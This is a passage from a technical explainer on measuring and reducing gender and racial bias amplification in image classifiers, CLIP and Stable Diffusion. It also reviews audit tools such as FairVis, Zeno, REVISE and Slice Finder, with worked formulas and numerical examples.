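Much of the amplification measured on COCO depended on the model's decision threshold. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the 2017 predictions and found that the model had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true share was 71.2%. When they moved the threshold until the two shares matched, amplification on the test images fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which adjusted the predictions towards the training ratios, had reduced it only to 0.021.

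The 2017 measure also ignores how common each group is. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO but only 56% of those pictured with ovens, so ovens appear with women more often than expected. The measure still classifies ovens as associated with men, because men are the majority in those images. When the model strengthened the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a 0.10 decrease in bias.

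Wang and Russakovsky's replacement compares each pair of group and task with what the group's overall share would predict. It also separates two kinds of error. In the first, the person's group influences the model's answer about the task:

Δ = P(predicted task | true group) − P(true task | true group).

In the second, the task influences the model's answer about the group:

Δ = P(predicted group | true task) − P(true group | true task).

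If a group and a task appear together less often than expected, the sign of Δ is reversed, so that a positive value always means a stronger association. The final score is the average over all pairs of group and task. Suppose a test set has 40 women, 30 of them painting, and 40 men, 10 of them painting. If a model labels 34 of the women and 10 of the men as painting, Δ is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for women and 0 for men. The average, 0.05, is the model's amplification from group to task.

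Whether a model gets the object or the gender wrong affects how to repair it. In the 2017 predictions, men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. The model labelled 78% of the people in keyboard pictures as men, when 70% were, but it detected keyboards in men's pictures less often than they occurred. Work on the object detector would not have fixed the gender labels. Few applications need to predict gender, and a developer could remove the problem entirely by not predicting it.

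Developers can't use either measure to judge whether the original association is acceptable. If 80% of the cooks in a test set are women and a model labels every picture correctly, the model's amplification is zero. Wang and Russakovsky also found that amplification can vary considerably between training runs with similar accuracy, so a small difference between two runs means little.

### Cues that nobody labelled

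Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether a model can still learn gender associations when it never has to predict gender and each object appears equally often with women and men. They used a measure they call leakage, for which they trained a second program, the attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from its labels alone. With equal numbers of women and men, blind guessing is right 50% of the time. On COCO's true labels, the attacker was right 67.72% of the time.

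They then trained another attacker on the outputs of an object-recognition model. Because the model makes mistakes, they compared this attacker with one trained on true labels, randomly altered to match the model's accuracy. They measured amplification as the difference between the two attackers' success rates. They repeated the test after removing images until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men.

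| Training set | True labels | Labels with random errors | Model's outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels contained almost no information about gender, but the models' outputs still contained some. This is probably because the researchers could balance only what was labelled, and COCO has labels for just 80 kinds of object. Wang and colleagues give the example of children in cooking pictures. Suppose the training labels for cooking are perfectly balanced, with women and men each appearing in 1,000 pictures and cooking in 100 of them. If children are often present when people cook, the model learns to treat a child as a sign of cooking.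 If children also appear in 200 of the women's other pictures and 50 of the men's, and the model wrongly reports cooking in a tenth of those, it makes 20 such errors for women and 5 for men.

In COCO, though, balancing did reduce the attacker's success on the model's outputs by seven percentage points, and amplification stayed level only because the comparison figure fell as well. The comparison also favours the attacker on the model's side, which received numerical scores while the other received only yes-or-no labels. Scores can carry more information, so some of the measured amplification may come from this difference. The difference cannot easily explain why the imSitu figure for the model's outputs barely moved, from 76.93% to 74.83%, since the attackers before and after balancing both received scores.

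Hiding the people did not remove the cues either. When Wang and colleagues blacked out every person's outline in COCO, the attacker still guessed gender correctly 65.72% of the time from the model's outputs. Adversarial training, which teaches the recognition model to do its task while making gender hard to recover from its internal numbers, worked better. It cut amplification on the original COCO images from 9.93 to 4.57 with little loss of accuracy. *DPA* (2024) uses an attacker to measure amplification in both directions, predicting the task from the group and the group from the task.

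### From LAION's captions to CLIP

Models trained on captioned images use whatever people wrote next to their pictures as labels. CLIP, a model that learns by matching images to their captions, turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers called a vector. It compares the vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If most captions containing "nurse" accompany pictures of women, a woman's appearance helps the model choose the right caption, and the vectors for pictures of women become more similar to the vector for the word.

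Girrbach and colleagues published the fullest direct test of this process in October 2025, using their gender labels for LAION-400M. They took lists of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. This left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another.

To measure a word's bias in the data, the researchers found every caption that contained it and kept the images that showed only women or only men. The bias is the share of those images that show women. If "dancer" appeared in the captions of 600 images of women and 200 of men, its bias would be 75%.

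To measure the same word's bias in CLIP, they compared it with a set of images of women, F, and a set of images of men, M:

d = (average similarity of the word to F − average similarity of the word to M) / standard deviation of its similarity to all the images.

A positive d means that CLIP places the word closer to pictures of women. Each word then becomes a point on a graph, with its bias in the data on one axis and its bias in CLIP on the other, and the researchers fitted the straight line that best predicts the second from the first. The quality of the fit is

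R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

R² is 0 if the line predicts no better than giving every word the average bias, and 1 if every point lies on the line. For the longer word list, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which of three image collections F and M came from, and was highest with images from LAION-400M itself. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models, although the fit was weaker for the shorter list, which has more general adjectives.

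Girrbach and colleagues also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written prompts. For each word, they generated pictures until 100 showed one person of clear gender, up to a limit of 500, and calculated the share of women. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of a larger LAION collection, so the test depends on words and genders going together in much the same way in both sets of data.

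### What the fit says about cause and size

The paper's abstract describes the result as predicting 60–70% of gender bias. That does not mean that 60–70% of the bias in any one word came from the data. R² describes the variation between words, and it contains no information about how large the bias is. Consider three imaginary models that generate pictures for three words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
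|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the training images | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Women generated by model A | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Women generated by model B | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Women generated by model C | 10% | 40% | 70% |

R² is 1 for all three models, although model A copies the data, model B exaggerates it and model C generates too few women for every word. The slope and height of the line distinguish them. For CLIP, even the slope and height would not measure amplification, because d and a percentage are in different units.

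The fit predicts the bias of individual words only roughly. An R² of 0.64 leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, so a word's typical distance from the line is 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) times the standard deviation of bias across words. An auditor who used the captions to predict which words lean towards women in the model would often be right, but should not rely on the prediction for a particular occupation.

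The data is a plausible source of much of the pattern, because CLIP learned from these captions and its training method favors copying their associations. But nobody in this study retrained the model on changed captions, so other causes could contribute to the correlation. For example, a word may pick up bias from words that often appear beside it. In Stable Diffusion, the part that processes the prompt came from a CLIP model whose training data is not public, and stereotypes in that data may resemble those in LAION.

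Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the concepts appeared with non-white people. If a group made up 2% of the images, for example, a word in 100 captions would come with about two images of that group, and perhaps one of a woman from it. The researchers also described the topics associated with 14 intersectional groups in the data, but did not show that those associations pass into a model. There is therefore good evidence that dataset counts predict a model's associations for women and men, but none for groups such as Black women.

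### When prompts do not match captions

An apparent increase in bias can also arise because researchers compare different kinds of text. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. They used four plain prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", and generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. They defined amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

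|% women generated − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|.

For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. But many of the training captions mention gender, and the prompts do not. Women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions included a gender word and 10% in those whose captions did not, the same share as in the generated images.

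People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, compared with 30% of the male ones. If 20 of 100 mechanics were women, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions without gender words, so women would make up only about 10% of that group. A model that matched the gender ratio in those images would seem to have halved the women's share.

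Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more and more like the prompts:

| Training captions and prompts | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

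The last figure is low partly because many of the captions specify which gender to draw. Excluding those captions gives a fairer estimate of 2.05. Some amplification remained unexplained for two of the four prompts. Wording mattered a good deal. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

Someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten, but this does change where a developer should look, because the problem lies less in how the model exaggerates its data than in what the captions leave out. It also suggests one reason why Girrbach and colleagues' line does not fit better, which is that their count for each word includes captions that mention gender, while their prompts for Stable Diffusion were gender-neutral.

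### Balancing the data for CLIP

The most direct way to test whether the data causes the bias is to change the data and train again. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues did this in *CLIP the Bias* (2024) with more than 150 models, each trained on a billion image–text pairs from WebLI, a web collection held by Google. Their algorithm weights the pairs so that women and men are equally common and gender has almost no correlation with any of a list of occupations. Sampling pairs by these weights removed about 10% of the data.

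They also tried a stricter version, adding proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase" to the list of things that should not correlate with gender. They did this because CLIP might still associate pilots with men, since cockpits resemble other machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The children in the cooking pictures raised the same problem.

Balancing the data reduced both measured kinds of bias, but the two responded differently. The first was a general preference for "man" over "woman" on images that gave no reason for either. Balancing reduced this preference and adding the proxies reduced it further, but training on more unbalanced data did not help. The preference depended heavily on the data used last in training, so switching to balanced data for only the final 10% reduced it substantially.

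The second was the association between gender and occupations, which grew as the models trained for longer on the original data. It changed gradually with the share of training that used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last. The proxies made this association worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once. Correction late in training is therefore a reasonable remedy for the general preference but a weak one for associations.

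In a final test with SigLIP, a newer model of the same kind, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed it a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman and had it choose which person had a given occupation. The table gives the gap between how often it chose each gender, for the occupation with the largest gap:

| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
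| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a gap of 38.8 means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it did so about 65% of the time. Changing the data changed the model, so the data causes part of the association, but most of the gap remained. The labels for gender and occupation came from automatic methods, and mistakes in them would have left some of the correlation in place.

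With the original CLIP design, balancing the data made the model better at naming objects but worse at matching pictures to captions, because the algorithm had removed many pictures of people. With SigLIP and better-filtered data, balancing slightly improved both.

### Larger datasets and stricter filters

Studies disagree on whether larger training sets reduce bias. Berg and others compared nine CLIP models and found less bias with larger training sets. Two more recent studies cited by Girrbach and colleagues, one by Al Sahili and others and one by Birhane and others, compared LAION-400M with a LAION collection of two billion pairs and found more bias with the larger one. In Birhane and others' study, this included labelling Black and Latino men as criminals. That finding concerns intersectional groups, but the study compared whole datasets and did not trace the label to particular captions.

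Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared far more models, 131 in all, trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 tests of whether a model places one group closer than another to pleasant words or pictures. The training dataset predicted the results better than any other factor they examined, and network design made little difference. This agrees with the balancing experiments, but the datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which feature matters.

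Filtering may contribute to bias. Developers often use a neural network to discard image-text pairs whose text seems to match the image poorly, because this improves the finished model. Ghate and colleagues found that models trained on datasets filtered this way tended to be more biased. They also report that better models are often more biased, but the strongest positive correlations they highlight are for tests comparing flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. In the first of these, "bias" means associating flowers with pleasantness more than insects. For gender, better models associated women less strongly with pleasantness and men more strongly.

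### Bias inherited through pre-training

Most developers take a pre-trained model like CLIP and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for their own task, so they need to know whether the model's associations survive fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, built a deliberately bad case by pre-training a network to tell women from men. They fine-tuned it on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 features, such as earrings or blond hair, and compared it with networks pre-trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces.

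For seven of the 11 features, the gender-trained network ended up no more biased than the others. For the other four, it had a larger gap between women's and men's false positive rates. The network was more likely to inherit bias when the feature was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when the feature was harder to see than gender. The difference between the networks disappeared after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

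Small changes to the fine-tuning data removed much of the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a widely used pre-trained network had a false positive rate 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the women's share in the fine-tuning images to 30%, the gap fell to 27 points and the AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. Giving more weight to existing images also helped, though less than replacing them. The test images kept their original 20% share, so the best training mix differed from the test mix.

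The result was similar for household objects from poorer countries, which ImageNet rarely shows. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, a network pre-trained on ImageNet recognised 8.4% of the objects, while one pre-trained on more diverse pictures recognised 13.1%. Raising the diverse share to 20%, about 13 more diverse images, brought the ImageNet network to 21.7%. These experiments used one fairly small type of network and allowed every layer to change, which makes fine-tuning most likely to replace what the network learned before.

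Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, asked the same question about CLIP. They connected each of 29 CLIP models to a language model with fixed parameters, then trained each pair to write captions or answer questions about pictures. Across 28 comparisons covering different groups, tasks and measures, they found no consistent relationship between a CLIP model's bias before this training and the bias of the finished system. They attribute this to each CLIP model having to adapt to the same language model, which made the CLIP models' internal representations more alike.

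Part of the difficulty may be measuring the original bias. Ramos and colleagues sorted their test photographs into clusters and found that the models' ranking by gender bias changed from one cluster to another. The model with the fourth-lowest bias over the whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars. The study also had only 29 models, so a rank correlation below about 0.37 would not reach statistical significance, and a modest amount of inheritance could have been missed.

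## How FairVis finds groups that a model serves badly

FairVis, a program built by Cabrera and colleagues, audits a model's predictions and shows the results in charts. It does not examine or display photographs. Its input is a table with one row per example, which lists a person's attributes, the model's output as a number from 0 to 1, and the true label, 0 or 1. The model has to be a binary classifier, one that chooses between two answers such as "smiling" and "not smiling". Cabrera and colleagues say that an auditor can load an image classifier's outputs if demographic data come with them, but their two demonstrations are about criminal risk scores and incomes.

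Most of the experiments so far compared groups that the researchers had chosen in advance. An auditor who doesn't know which groups to choose has many to search through. Suppose a table has six attributes with five values each. A group can have any of the five values on an attribute or leave that attribute open, which makes 6⁶ − 1 = 46,655 possible groups.

### Comparing chosen groups

FairVis first shows a bar chart of each attribute. An auditor who ticks "race" and "sex" gets every combination of the two, while ticking "Black" and "female" gives only that group. For each group, the program counts the right and wrong predictions and calculates up to ten measures. Eight of them form pairs that add up to 100%:

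| Among these cases | Share the model gets right | Share it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True label positive | Recall | False negative rate |
| True label negative | Specificity | False positive rate |
| Prediction positive | Precision | False discovery rate |
| Prediction negative | Negative predictive value | False omission rate |

The other two are accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. FairVis draws a separate strip for each measure the auditor selects, with a mark for every group and another for the dataset's average. Pointing at a group highlights its mark on every strip, so the auditor can see whether a group with low recall also has a high false positive rate. A slider hides small groups, whose results may be largely due to chance.

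The auditor can also compare two groups side by side and see each group's label balance, which is the split between positive and negative true labels. If 95% of a group are not smiling, a model that never predicts a smile is right 95% of the time for that group but has a recall of zero.

### Suggesting groups by clustering

FairVis can suggest groups that the auditor has not thought of. It finds them with K-means, a method that divides the rows of the table into K clusters of similar examples. A script first converts the attributes into numbers by one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column containing 1 if the person has that value and 0 otherwise. The squared distance between two people is then twice the number of attributes on which they differ.

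K-means picks K starting points and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each point to the average of the people assigned to it, reassigns everyone, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. FairVis calculates its measures for each cluster, and the auditor can sort the clusters to put the worst first.

The auditor sets the number of clusters, K, and this choice can determine whether the tool finds a disparity. In the first section's example of 400 faces, lighter women and darker men had a 25% error rate, and the other two groups had 5%. With K = 2, the best division separates either women from men or lighter from darker faces, and both clusters have an error rate of 15%. With K = 4, the clusters match the four groups and the disparity appears.

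The clustering ignores the model's errors, so it isolates a badly served group only if the group's members also resemble one another on the attributes in the table. Cabrera and colleagues consider this an advantage because the auditor can rank the same clusters by any measure. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) object in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that the members of a cluster can still vary so much that the cluster is hard to interpret. Their program, Slice Finder, looks for groups with exact definitions instead.

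FairVis describes a cluster by the attributes on which its members mostly agree. For cluster k and attribute i, it calculates the same entropy that measured the diversity of whole datasets earlier:

S(k, i) = −Σ (N_kv / N_k) ln(N_kv / N_k),

where N_k is the number of people in the cluster, N_kv is the number of them with value v, and the sum covers all the attribute's values. The lower the entropy, the more alike the members are. For a cluster that is 99% male, the entropy of sex is

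−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056,

or about 0.06 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). An even split gives 0.69. FairVis lists the attributes from lowest entropy to highest, each with its commonest value and a small chart of all its values.

This order can mislead, because entropy can be higher for an attribute with more possible values. Suppose 60% of the people in a cluster are in their twenties and the other 40% are spread evenly over eight other age bands. The cluster has equal numbers of women and men. The entropy is 1.50 for age and 0.69 for sex, so FairVis lists sex first, although age describes the cluster much better. An auditor would have to notice this from the charts.

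### Finding similar groups

After finding a badly served group, an auditor may want to know whether similar groups have the same problem. FairVis measures how far apart two clusters are by adding up the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) over all the attributes f:

D(k, k′) = Σ JS(G_kf ‖ G_k′f),

where G_kf is the distribution of attribute f in cluster k. The JS divergence of two distributions P and Q is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

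JS(P ‖ Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2.

If one cluster is 99% male and another is 50% male, their average is 74.5% male, which has an entropy of 0.568. The clusters' own entropies are 0.056 and 0.693, so the divergence for sex is 0.568 − (0.056 + 0.693)/2, or about 0.19. It would be 0 if both clusters had the same share of men, and 0.69 if one were all male and the other all female.

For two groups that the auditor has defined exactly, such as Black women and Black men, each attribute contributes 0 if the groups share its value and 0.69 if they don't, so the total only reflects how many attributes differ. (The paper gives these two cases the wrong way round.) For such groups, FairVis instead changes one or two of a group's values and looks for the largest changes in performance. If Black women have much lower recall than Black men, sex may matter to the model. If both have low recall,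 the auditor should probably examine Black people as a whole.

### The COMPAS demonstration

Cabrera and colleagues' first demonstration uses COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend on a scale from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica had gathered the scores and found that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The researchers treat a score of 5 or more as a positive prediction. The true label is positive if police arrested the defendant for another crime within two years of release.

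In the FairVis paper's example, an imaginary data scientist generates a group for every combination of race and sex. The groups' accuracies range from around 50% to 100%. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool rated as risky, is highest for African-American men, at 43%, compared with a dataset average of about 29%. Accuracy is very similar for African-American and Caucasian men, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed this disparity.

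The two groups also differ in label balance. Almost 60% of the African-American men have a positive label, compared with just over 40% of the Caucasian men. Cabrera and colleagues consider the gap in false positive rates suspicious partly because it is far larger than this difference. But comparing the size of the two gaps is not a reliable test. Suppose a model has a recall of 70% and a precision of 70% for two groups of 100 people:

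| | Positive labels | True positives | False positives | Negative labels | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 45% |
| Group B | 40 | 28 | 12 | 60 | 20% |

The share of positive labels differs by 20 percentage points between the two groups, which makes their false positive rates differ by 25 points even though the model has the same recall and precision for both. With a precision of 60%, the difference would be 39 points. Cabrera and colleagues cite proofs of a more general result, that a model can't satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once when groups differ in how often the label is positive. The higher false positive rate still harms the people whom the tool wrongly rates as risky. That rate also depends on the labels, which record arrests, not crimes.

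The data scientist then sorts the suggested clusters by false positive rate. The first few consist mainly of African-American men. The fifth has 249 people, mostly Caucasian women with a felony charge, and a false positive rate of 39%. About 55% of them have a negative label, so the rate is based on roughly 137 people, of whom about 53 received a risky score. The fifth cluster better illustrates what clustering can add, since someone who suspected only racial bias would not have checked that group.

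The paper suggests that the group may have been too small for training to give it much weight, or that the type of model may have been too simple. The first explanation is based on a confusion between two datasets. ProPublica compiled this table to examine COMPAS, which already existed, so 249 is the number of such people in the audit data. The table doesn't show how many were in the data used to develop COMPAS.

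### The income demonstration

The second demonstration uses the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers often use to predict whether a person earns more or less than $50,000 a year. The model is a small neural network with 85% accuracy. The imaginary data scientist notices that men make up more than two-thirds of the records and compares the sexes to see what effect this has.

Accuracy is almost 10 percentage points higher for women, the smaller group, but precision and recall are higher for men. This could happen if few of the women had high incomes, because a model could then be right about most of them by predicting a low one. Chung and colleagues found a similar result with a different type of model on the same census data, with an average loss of 0.41 for about 20,000 men and 0.22 for about 10,000 women. In both cases, it would have been wrong to infer from the record counts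 that the model was less accurate for women.

The suggested cluster with the lowest accuracy, about 71%, consists mainly of married women. FairVis describes it by three attributes: sex is "Female", marital status is "Married-civ-spouse" and relationship is "Wife". These overlap almost completely, but K-means counts a difference on each separately. Overlapping columns therefore strongly influence which clusters appear.

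Among the similar groups the data scientist looks at, the model is least accurate for married women listed as somebody's "own-child". This group has only 44 people, fewer than 20% of whom have a positive label. The data scientist suspects that the small size and uneven labels explain the low accuracy. But uneven labels should make high accuracy easier to reach, since a model that gave everyone in this group a negative prediction would be right more than 80% of the time. The model may have learned that married people often have high incomes and wrongly applied this to those who live with their parents. Both explanations are guesses until someone changes the data or the model and trains again.

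### What an image auditor would see

Suppose an auditor tests a smile detector on 2,000 photographs with labels for perceived gender, perceived skin tone and lighting. These are three rows of the table:

| Gender | Skin tone | Lighting | Model's output | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Darker | Dim | 0.31 | 1 |
| Man | Lighter | Bright | 0.92 | 1 |
| Woman | Lighter | Bright | 0.64 | 0 |

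If an output above 0.5 counts as a smile, the model misses the first person's smile, detects the second's and wrongly detects one for the third. The auditor selects gender and skin tone, and FairVis calculates the measures for the four resulting groups. Half of the people in each group are smiling.

| | Photographs | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter men | 800 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
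| Lighter women | 600 | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Darker men | 400 | 93% | 93% | 7% |
| Darker women | 200 | 81% | 70% | 8% |

On the strip for recall, the mark for darker women is far from the other three, while on the strip for false positives all four are close together. The problem is therefore missed smiles. Label balance cannot explain it, because every group has the same balance. Darker women are also the smallest group in the test photographs, but this does not show that the model trained on too few of them, because the training set may have had a different mix.

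The auditor then adds lighting to the comparison and finds these results for the women who are smiling:

| | Dim photographs | Bright photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 36 of 60 detected (60%) | 34 of 40 (85%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Lighter women | 18 of 30 detected (60%) | 261 of 270 (97%) | 279 of 300 (93%) |

The gap in recall is 23 points overall, 12 points in bright photographs and zero in dim ones. Part of the overall gap exists because a larger share of the photographs of darker-skinned women are dim. If nobody had recorded the lighting, FairVis would have shown the gap but not this pattern, and the auditor would have had to open the image files in another program to notice it.

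Even with the lighting column, the table does not prove that dim light causes the missed smiles. The auditor could test this by brightening the same photographs and running the model again. To test whether more photographs of darker-skinned women in the training set would help, the auditor would have to retrain the model with a different mix, as in the experiments described earlier.

The suggested clusters would add little for a table like this. Two genders, two skin tones and two kinds of lighting make only eight full combinations, which FairVis can display all at once. Even FairFace's 126 combinations of race, age and gender would fit on a strip, although many of the marks would overlap. Clustering is more useful when a table has dozens of columns, such as clothing, pose, background and camera type.

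### How well the suggestions work

Cabrera and colleagues write in their 2019 paper that FairVis's clusters often gave useful suggestions, but they did not test how often those suggestions include the groups that a model serves worst. One way to test this would be to train a model that fails on a known group, then check whether that group appears near the top of the list. They propose a similar test as future work, using datasets in which the important underperforming groups are already known.

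The demonstrations also do not test whether people can use the tool well. Both involve imaginary users, and the first reaches a conclusion that ProPublica had already published. The paper reports no user study, so it provides no evidence on whether auditors find more disparities with FairVis than with an ordinary spreadsheet, or whether they draw correct conclusions from the disparities they find.

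The part of FairVis that compares chosen groups needs less validation, because it uses standard formulas and an auditor can check every number. Its results are as reliable as the labels and group sizes allow. The suggestions are best treated as places to look, and an auditor should check a suspicious cluster on new data before trying to fix the model.

### Later tools from the same researchers

*Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022), one of several related tools that FairVis researchers later worked on, replaces K-means with Slice Finder, so every suggested group has an exact definition. It limits groups to two attributes to keep the results easy to understand. This excludes groups that need three, such as Black women aged 20 to 29.

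Four data scientists and engineers each tried Visual Auditor for an hour on income or credit data. All four found it easy to understand and wanted to use it again. But they worked at Fiddler AI, which also employed several of the tool's developers, and the study did not measure whether the participants' conclusions about the models were right.

*Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) displays the examples themselves, including images, audio and text, which the smile-detector audit did not do. An auditor can write a short function that adds a column to the table, such as each photograph's brightness. Another function can alter the photographs, for instance by darkening them, to show how the results change. Zeno also tracks a group's results across versions of a model and can give a warning if accuracy for the group falls below a chosen level.

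Zeno's developers interviewed 18 people who work with machine learning, then had four others use the tool on models or generated images they were studying. One was auditing a breast-cancer detector that had 80% accuracy on 6,635 images, which came with very little other information. After adding dozens of columns calculated from the images, this person found that the model did worse on denser breast tissue, which is also difficult for human radiologists. Another confirmed a suspicion that a model for classifying phone screenshots did worse on the types of screen that were rare in the dataset. A third searched two million Stable Diffusion images for prompts containing "scientist" and found only men in the results.

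These cases are better evidence of usefulness than FairVis's imaginary users, but each person used Zeno for only about an hour, and there was no comparison with other methods. Zeno also does not suggest groups automatically, a feature its developers left for later work. A user has to think of a group or notice it while looking through the data.

*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) returned to automatic suggestions. It searches for groups with exact definitions and lets the user change what counts as interesting without starting again. It also maps how much the groups overlap, so the user can see if, for example, five suggestions contain mostly the same people. In a study with 13 data scientists, participants particularly valued finding attributes they had not expected to matter. Like FairVis, Divisi works best with a table of meaningful attributes.

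FairVis's first author also helped test whether people correctly interpret groups suggested by programs that work directly on images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at groups of COCO photographs and described the kind of photograph they thought an object detector handled badly. The researchers then measured the detector's accuracy on other photographs that fitted each description, and counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below normal. With two grouping programs, 49% and 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between 73% and 35% was statistically significant.

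Descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. For 75% of the groups that the two programs produced, the three students who saw the group did not all describe it the same way. The study did not test FairVis, whose clusters come with a list of attributes, but FairVis users face a similar risk. An auditor who sees low accuracy in a cluster of mostly married women may conclude that the model fails on married women in general, when the errors could come from a narrower group within the cluster.

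## Tools that search image collections and image models

FairVis needs a table of people's attributes and a model's predictions. Auditors often have a collection of photographs but no model yet, or a model and thousands of photographs with no record of who is in them. The material they start with limits which tools they can use and which biases they can find.

### A dataset and its annotations

REVISE, a program by Wang and colleagues, audits a dataset without testing a model. It takes the images and any annotations they have, such as object names, boxes around people, perceived gender or the photograph's location, and reports patterns involving objects, people and geography. It fills some gaps in the annotations using other models, such as one that recognises types of scene, and these models may have biases of their own.

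REVISE measures how much of the picture each person fills, how far they are from the centre, and which scenes and objects appear with them. It also trains a simple classifier to distinguish pictures of women from pictures of men that contain the same object. In OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs, this revealed that men in sports uniforms were usually playing outdoors, while women were often indoors or in swimsuits.

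Another measure estimates whether a person is using an object or is merely near it:

distance = (distance between the centres of person and object) / √(area of person × area of object),

with both areas as fractions of the picture. The division is needed because things far from the camera look small and close together. If the centres are 0.3 apart in a picture with sides of length 1, the distance is 1.2 when person and object each fill 25% of the picture and 7.5 when each fills 4%.

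In OpenImages, organs (the musical instrument) showed no significant difference in how often they appeared with women and men, but the men were closer to them. The men were usually playing, while the women were often just in the same room. Counting how often organs appeared with each gender would have missed this difference. Distance is only a rough measure of who is using an object, though. On hand-labelled photographs of six other objects, it identified the user with 67% to 88% accuracy, and Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off distances using those same photographs.

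In COCO, men filled 26.8% of the picture on average and women 13.8%. People with darker skin also tended to be smaller and further from the centre. The gender labels came from captions, and caption writers often call a figure a man when they cannot tell the person's gender. But this habit would add small figures to the men's group and lower its average, so it cannot explain why men appear larger.

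Using REVISE, Wang and colleagues also found that North America and Europe supplied 85.5% of COCO's images of lighter-skinned people and 58.2% of its few images of darker-skinned people, although only a small share of the world's darker-skinned people live there. A user could give REVISE combined labels such as "darker-skinned woman", but Wang and colleagues analysed gender and skin tone separately. They leave users to decide which patterns are harmful.

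Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, studied why neural networks can tell large datasets apart. Without using any annotations, they had one AI model caption images from three datasets and another summarise the captions. One dataset had many outdoor scenes with people, and another had many digital graphics. The study did not examine social bias, so its results do not show whether captions would reveal differences between groups of people.

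### Searching combinations of labels

If the test images have attribute labels, a program can search combinations of labels for high error. Slice Finder, by Chung and colleagues, works from the top down. It first tests slices with one attribute value, such as women or dim photographs, then adds a second value, then a third. It compares the model's loss on each slice with its loss on everything else:

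effect size = √2 × (average loss on the slice − average loss on the rest) / √(variance on the slice + variance on the rest).

Slice Finder reports a slice if its effect size reaches a threshold the auditor chooses and the difference is statistically significant. It does not then test narrower groups within that slice, which keeps the list short but can hide an intersectional group. The table applies the formula to Microsoft's 2017 results in *Gender Shades*, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer.

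| Group | Error rate | Error rate for everyone else | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.8% | 2.7% | 0.33 |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.8% | 0.7% | 0.49 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 2.4% | 0.60 |

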